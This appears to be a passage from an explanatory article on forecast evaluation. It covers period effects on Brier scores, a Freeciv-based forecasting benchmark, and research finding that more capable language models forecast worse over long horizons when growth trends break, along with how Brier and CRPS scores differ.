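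The correction fails when all questions come from one period. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the second term cancels almost all of the first. For the 1,265 questions, the correction would give an error of about 0.0002 instead of the true 0.031. With a single period, researchers have to take the size of the period effect from other data or state that they do not know it. Even four periods give only a rough estimate of τ, with an error of about 40%. If neighboring quarters belong to the same regime, they do not count as fully separate periods.

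Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of this noise, because some periods are hard for both. Some noise remains, especially when the models expect different base rates. If one forecaster always says 20% and another always says 40%, the first has a Brier score 0.04 better in a period where 20% of questions resolve yes and 0.04 worse in a period where 40% do. Adding more questions from the first period would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion that the first forecaster is more skilled.

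In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone secretly tosses a fair coin to decide whether a second coin will land heads two thirds or one third of the time. A gambler who always gives heads a probability of two thirds gets an average logarithmic score (higher is better) of −0.64 if the second coin favors heads and −0.87 if it favors tails. An honest forecaster, who says 50%, gets −0.69 either way. The gambler does worse on average over the two possibilities. But if the coin favors heads, the gambler's lead after 1,000 flips would be more than five times its ordinary standard error, which does not account for the fact that all the flips depend on one hidden toss.

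### Building worlds in which the trend breaks

Researchers can simulate more periods when history contains too few. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a benchmark from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations grow, trade and fight. A language model gets a report on the first 60 turns and forecasts the state of the game up to 210 turns later. No model can have memorized the outcome, and the researchers don't have to wait for it. They can also copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and compare forecasts with the result. They also propose running each game many times from the same position, which would show how likely an event was rather than just whether it happened once.

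*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) uses these games and several other datasets to test what happens when a growing quantity stops growing. It evaluates 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranks them by an index of performance on standard benchmarks. For each quantity, such as the money in a treasury, a model had to give its median forecast and its 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles. These were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect calculates a Brier score for every possible threshold and adds them up.

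The table shows the rank correlation between a model's capability and the accuracy of its forecasts. A negative number means that more capable models did worse.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated games | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Simulated games | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | 210 days | +0.61 |
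| US measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Twelve episodes of hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

In the games, the sign of the correlation depended on whether the quantity could fall. At 210 turns, the correlation was negative for treasury, territory, population and number of cities. It was positive for number of technologies, which cannot fall, and for an overall score that rarely does. Only the treasury correlation was statistically significant on its own.

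To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which daily infections grow exponentially until a public health measure reduces transmission. The models saw 60 days of rising numbers without being told what the numbers represented. In the control, the numbers rose in a straight line and then dropped in a similar way, and more capable models did better. They also did better when the drop was permanent. A break in the trend was therefore not enough on its own to make more capable models do worse.

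The difference comes from how errors grow. If a model expects a quantity to rise by 6% a day and the true rate is 5%, its forecast after 210 days will be about seven times too high even if the trend continues. If the trend is linear and the model expects a rise of 6 units a day instead of 5, the forecast increase will be only 20% too large. Merrill and colleagues did not test exponential growth without a break, so the experiments do not show how much of the effect requires one.

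The researchers also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All four continued the same 100 epidemics and 100 straight lines. At 210 days, the further training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This never happened with the straight lines. The larger model was also worse than the smaller one before any further training. These comparisons are better evidence than the correlations, because models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability. But the researchers gave every version a bare list of numbers to continue, which is not how people normally use the assistant versions.

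The measles data is the most important of the real datasets because it covers every usable season in every state before the vaccine, 1,339 series in all. For COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, the researchers chose cases in which they knew the trend had broken, so those results cannot show how often models fail this way. The ranking still reversed at long horizons in the measles data. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

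### A trend the model knew would end

The models usually had the relevant knowledge. When asked directly what was happening in each country during the hyperinflation episodes, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

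This fault differs from learning the base rate of a training period. The model recalled that such trends end, but gave that knowledge too little weight against the numbers in the prompt. Adding a warning that the trend might not continue made no difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation and helped only partly for house prices. Telling the models what the numbers represented changed the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39 but had no effect for hyperinflation. The COVID-19 improvement is hard to interpret because the prompt named the country and the start date, and a capable model may remember the case counts.

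Merrill and colleagues trace the problem to the upper end of the forecasts. More capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the growth but left their 10th percentile about where it was. Their ranges were therefore wider, so they were not simply overconfident. They were also better calibrated by one measure, which is how often the true value falls below the 90th percentile. This should happen 90% of the time, and more capable models came closer to that rate. Across all models, it happened in only 61% of the long-range game forecasts and 21% of the measles forecasts at 16 weeks. Most measles forecasts were thus too low, so the capable models' poor averages must come largely from a minority of forecasts that were far too high. Several models had average errors above 100,000 cases.

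### Why Brier scores hid the problem

On the games' yes-or-no questions, more capable models had better Brier scores (correlation +0.45). To check whether the type of question was responsible, the researchers took the percentile forecasts for the four quantities that could fall and converted them into probabilities of exceeding the typical outcome. For the same forecasts, capability correlated with performance at +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under CRPS. On measles, the Brier score favored more capable models at all nine thresholds the researchers tried.

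Suppose two forecasters each gave an 80% chance that a value would be 100, and it turns out to be 100. The first put the remaining 20% on 200, and the second put it on 20,000. Both forecasts imply a 20% chance that the value would exceed 150, so both get a Brier score of 0.04 on that question. Their CRPS is 0.04 times the distance between the true value and the high one, which is 4 for the first forecaster and 796 for the second. The Brier score for a single threshold cannot exceed 1, no matter how far the forecast is from the true value.

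Both scores are valid: the first is enough for someone who only needs to know whether cases will exceed a hospital's capacity, while someone deciding how many beds to build needs the second. Merrill and colleagues recommend that evaluations of language models report a score that covers extreme values too. A few enormous misses can dominate an average CRPS, so a median would be a useful addition.

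The Brier scores in the games should also be compared with a reference forecast. Lee and colleagues report an average score of 0.264 for nine models at the longest horizon, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. More capable models may have outperformed the others on these questions without forecasting them well.

### What data from one regime cannot reveal

No test on past data can distinguish between models whose forecasts differ only under conditions missing from that data. Suppose house prices rose throughout a lender's records. One model predicts that a certain type of borrower defaults 6% of the time whatever happens to prices. Another predicts 6% while prices rise and 30% if they fall. Both give the same forecast for every loan in the records, so they get the same score on every baseline comparison, resampled yes-rate and held-out year, however much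 data from that period is used.

If conditions barely changed during the training period, a test needs variation from another source. Analysts in 2006 compared cities where house prices had risen by different amounts. Weather forecasters can use climates simulated from physics. A lender can also create variation, for instance by interviewing a random half of its loan applicants and checking whether the other half default more often. Each source requires an assumption. Comparing cities, for example, assumes that borrowers where prices are rising slowly resemble borrowers where prices are falling, which a lender cannot confirm from its own records.

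A simulation also doesn't show how likely the change is in the real world, because its builders decide how often trends break, directly or through the rules they choose. In 91% of the Freeciv worlds, a civilization's treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak. The games are therefore a demanding test of how a model handles a collapse, but a model trained on them would learn the game's base rate, which has no bearing on how often real governments run out of money.
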